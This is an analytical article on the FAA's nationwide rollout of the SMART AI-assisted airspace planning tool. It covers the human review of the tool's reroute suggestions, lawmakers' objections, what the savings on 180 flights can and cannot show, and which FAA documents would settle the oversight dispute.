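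The FAA also relies on human review. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that specialists in Washington check each suggestion, then pass it to the command centre and the local facility, which can refuse it. Experiments on people working with automated advice only partly support this safeguard, but a traffic manager with two hours to consider a reroute is in a better position than a controller with six seconds to respond to an alert.

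Local managers know which routes are awkward and who is off sick, but they know less about the rest of the country. OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports Bedford as saying that no FAA facility could see the whole national airspace in a unified way. A manager in Atlanta can judge whether a suggestion suits Atlanta, but may have to rely on SMART to predict whether the same plan will overload Jacksonville. The command centre is better able to check that prediction if its staff have a source other than SMART's own forecast.

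The number of SMART's suggestions that staff refuse would help show whether the review works. If staff refused 20 of 200, they probably checked them. If they refused none, the suggestions may all have been right, or staff may have stopped checking. Planting mistakes among the suggestions would show which had happened.

The embedded safety officer can raise problems early, while they are easy to fix, but cannot replace an overseer from outside the project. It also matters whether the officer can delay a launch or only advise against it.

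### What the critics object to

The October letter's signatories complained that they had seen no safety evaluation or test report. They had also heard that front-line safety staff learned of the launch a few days ahead or not at all. Officials have since said that phased testing, employee training and assessments preceded the expansion. Both accounts could be true if the FAA trained traffic managers but told controllers very little, or if most of the training came after September. Dated training records would show who received which training and when.

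The controllers' union said it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and therefore could not judge the effect on its members, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Airlines were much more closely involved. ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool* quotes Delta's chief executive as saying his company was "actively engaged in the development process". Airlines have supported SMART in public, but Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National, said they were reportedly "panicking" in private about the hasty launch, according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'*.

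Consulting the airlines made sense, since they file the flight plans that SMART is supposed to improve. But airlines mainly notice delays and fuel, while controllers notice when a plan that looks efficient on a screen brings two busy streams of traffic together at a bad place. The FAA could have learned this from controllers without giving their union a veto, by asking a few at each centre to comment on a month of suggestions before anyone used them.

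The November letter also mentions reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised concerns about the pace of the launch. The reports are unproven, but they deserve attention because the NTSB had heard similar accounts from the Washington tower. If staff are afraid to criticize SMART, a lack of complaints is poor evidence that it works.

The signers of these letters are all Democrats questioning a Republican administration, and some of their language is stronger than their evidence. Beyer spoke of a system that "holds Americans' lives in its hands", although SMART does not separate aircraft. Some of his worries eased after he spoke to Bedford, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, but he still signed the October letter. Most of that letter's questions are ordinary, and the FAA should be able to answer several by releasing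 documents its own procedures require.

### What 30 flight-hours can show

*Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) cites an FAA statement that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is fewer than four flights a day, with a total saving of 30 flight-hours and about 14,400 gallons of fuel.

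The 180 rerouted flights are enough to measure a time saving if the comparison is fair. Suppose flight times on these routes have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and the FAA compares the rerouted flights with 180 similar flights that kept their original routes. The standard error of the difference would be about 1.6 minutes, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an average saving of 10 minutes.

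The figures don't explain what the FAA compared. If it subtracted the actual flight time from a forecast for the original route, the calculated saving depends on that forecast. If it compared two forecasts, the result would be less reliable, because SMART tends to recommend routes whose flight times it has underestimated. In the example with ten equally fast routes, 7.7 minutes of the apparent saving would not be real. A rerouted flight can also delay others already using its new route, so the FAA should measure delay across all the affected flights.

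Even a perfectly accurate count of minutes saved would not measure safety. If none of the 180 flights had an accident, the 3/*n* rule would establish with 95 percent confidence only that the accident rate is below about 1 in 60 flights.

Tracking warning signs that occur more often would not help much at this scale either. Suppose 1 percent of reroutes normally send an aircraft into airspace that already has more traffic than planned. The FAA would expect about two such cases in 180 flights. If SMART doubled the risk, the FAA would expect about four, and an alarm set to go off at five cases would do so less than a third of the time. The nationwide expansion should produce better evidence, as long as someone records these cases.

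As an example of what SMART might do, Bedford told the subcommittee about a storm that had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. This is plausible, and avoiding many diversions at once could well make controllers' work safer. The FAA could check his claim by running SMART on the data available that morning. Because one storm chosen afterwards is weak evidence, it should also test SMART on every other storm of the season, including those where its forecasts would have led planners to send aircraft the wrong way.

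### Which documents would settle the dispute

Sound oversight of such a launch depends on six decisions. Some information about each is public, but for most of them the key document is missing from the public debate.

| Decision | What is public | Open question | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk rating | SMART plans traffic and does not separate aircraft | Which hazards the ATO found and how it rated them | The signed Safety Risk Management Document |
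| Overseer's role | A safety officer works inside the project | Whether the AOV observed, reviewed or objected | The AOV's written comments, or its record of the risk panel |
| Targets | Fewer delays, less fuel, and the savings on 180 flights | What result would have prevented the expansion | An evaluation plan dated before 21 September |
| Named executive | Bedford led the programme and launched it with Duffy | Who decided that it was ready | The In-Service Decision, the FAA's formal approval for operational use |
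| Approval evidence | Officials say that testing and assessments took place | How SMART performed in bad weather or with missing data | The test reports and the AI impact assessment |
| Stopping rule | A facility can refuse a suggestion | Who can suspend the whole tool, and on what signal | The monitoring plan and operating procedures |

A risk panel would probably rate most of SMART's hazards as medium or low, because there is usually time to slow traffic down after a wrong forecast. The ATO can accept risks at those levels without the AOV's approval, so a lack of approval would not show that the FAA broke its rules.

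The assessment should still include some bad scenarios. For example, the staffing data could be out of date, and SMART could send a normal flow of aircraft to a facility where one controller is covering two positions, as one was at the Washington tower on the night of the collision. With SMART in use nationwide, the same bad data could also affect several centres at once. An assessment for three airports would not cover that, so the FAA should have revised it before 10 November. The dates on the document would show whether it did, so they matter as much as the rating.

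The AOV can attend risk panels and ask the ATO for any record, so it may have examined SMART without announcing it. Neither the FAA's fact sheet nor MeriTalk's account of the hearing mentions an AOV review. The FAA could easily say whether one took place, and could publish any comments the AOV made with security details removed.

A determined Administrator can get a useful tool into service years earlier than a committee would, but Bedford's personal leadership of SMART puts the AOV in an especially awkward position. If the AOV and the ATO disagree about the tool, Bedford settles the dispute, and his own reputation is at stake. The members of Congress were right to ask whether the ATO or the department's leadership chose the launch date. For a project like this, the AOV should send any unresolved objection to Congress and the inspector general as well as to the Administrator.

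The October letter asks whether the department has classed SMART as high-impact under M-25-21, a federal memorandum on AI, and requests the written determination and any waiver. SMART's entry in the federal AI inventory, the list of AI uses that agencies publish each year, should also show this classification. But the inventory can lag behind a launch, so the determination would be better evidence.

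Airlines that use Flyways may provide some evidence for SMART. Their experience can show whether the company's weather and traffic forecasts are accurate, but it is less useful for judging a national plan. Alaska Airlines can send ten flights through an empty stretch of airspace without filling it, but that airspace will not stay empty if SMART recommends it to every airline. SMART is supposed to account for this by considering all flights together, and the FAA needs to run its own tests of whether it does.

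The plan's targets need a date to show they were set in advance, because people who have seen the results can always find a measure that improved. A useful plan would have stated how much time SMART had to save, how accurate its forecasts had to be, and how many overloads would rule out an expansion. If the FAA wrote such a plan in September, releasing it would answer much of the criticism. If not, it can still write one for next summer before the thunderstorms begin.

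A stopping rule would be easy to write now, while the old flow management system still works. The command centre could suspend SMART's suggestions in a region when its traffic forecasts miss by more than a set amount on three days in a month, or when an accepted reroute overloads a controller. The rule would require a log of every suggestion, who accepted or refused it, and what happened to the traffic. The October letter asks whether the FAA keeps such a log. Without one, traffic managers might notice a bad day but would struggle to tell whether SMART caused it. Suspending the tool will become harder as the FAA retires the old system and airlines plan their schedules around SMART's forecasts.
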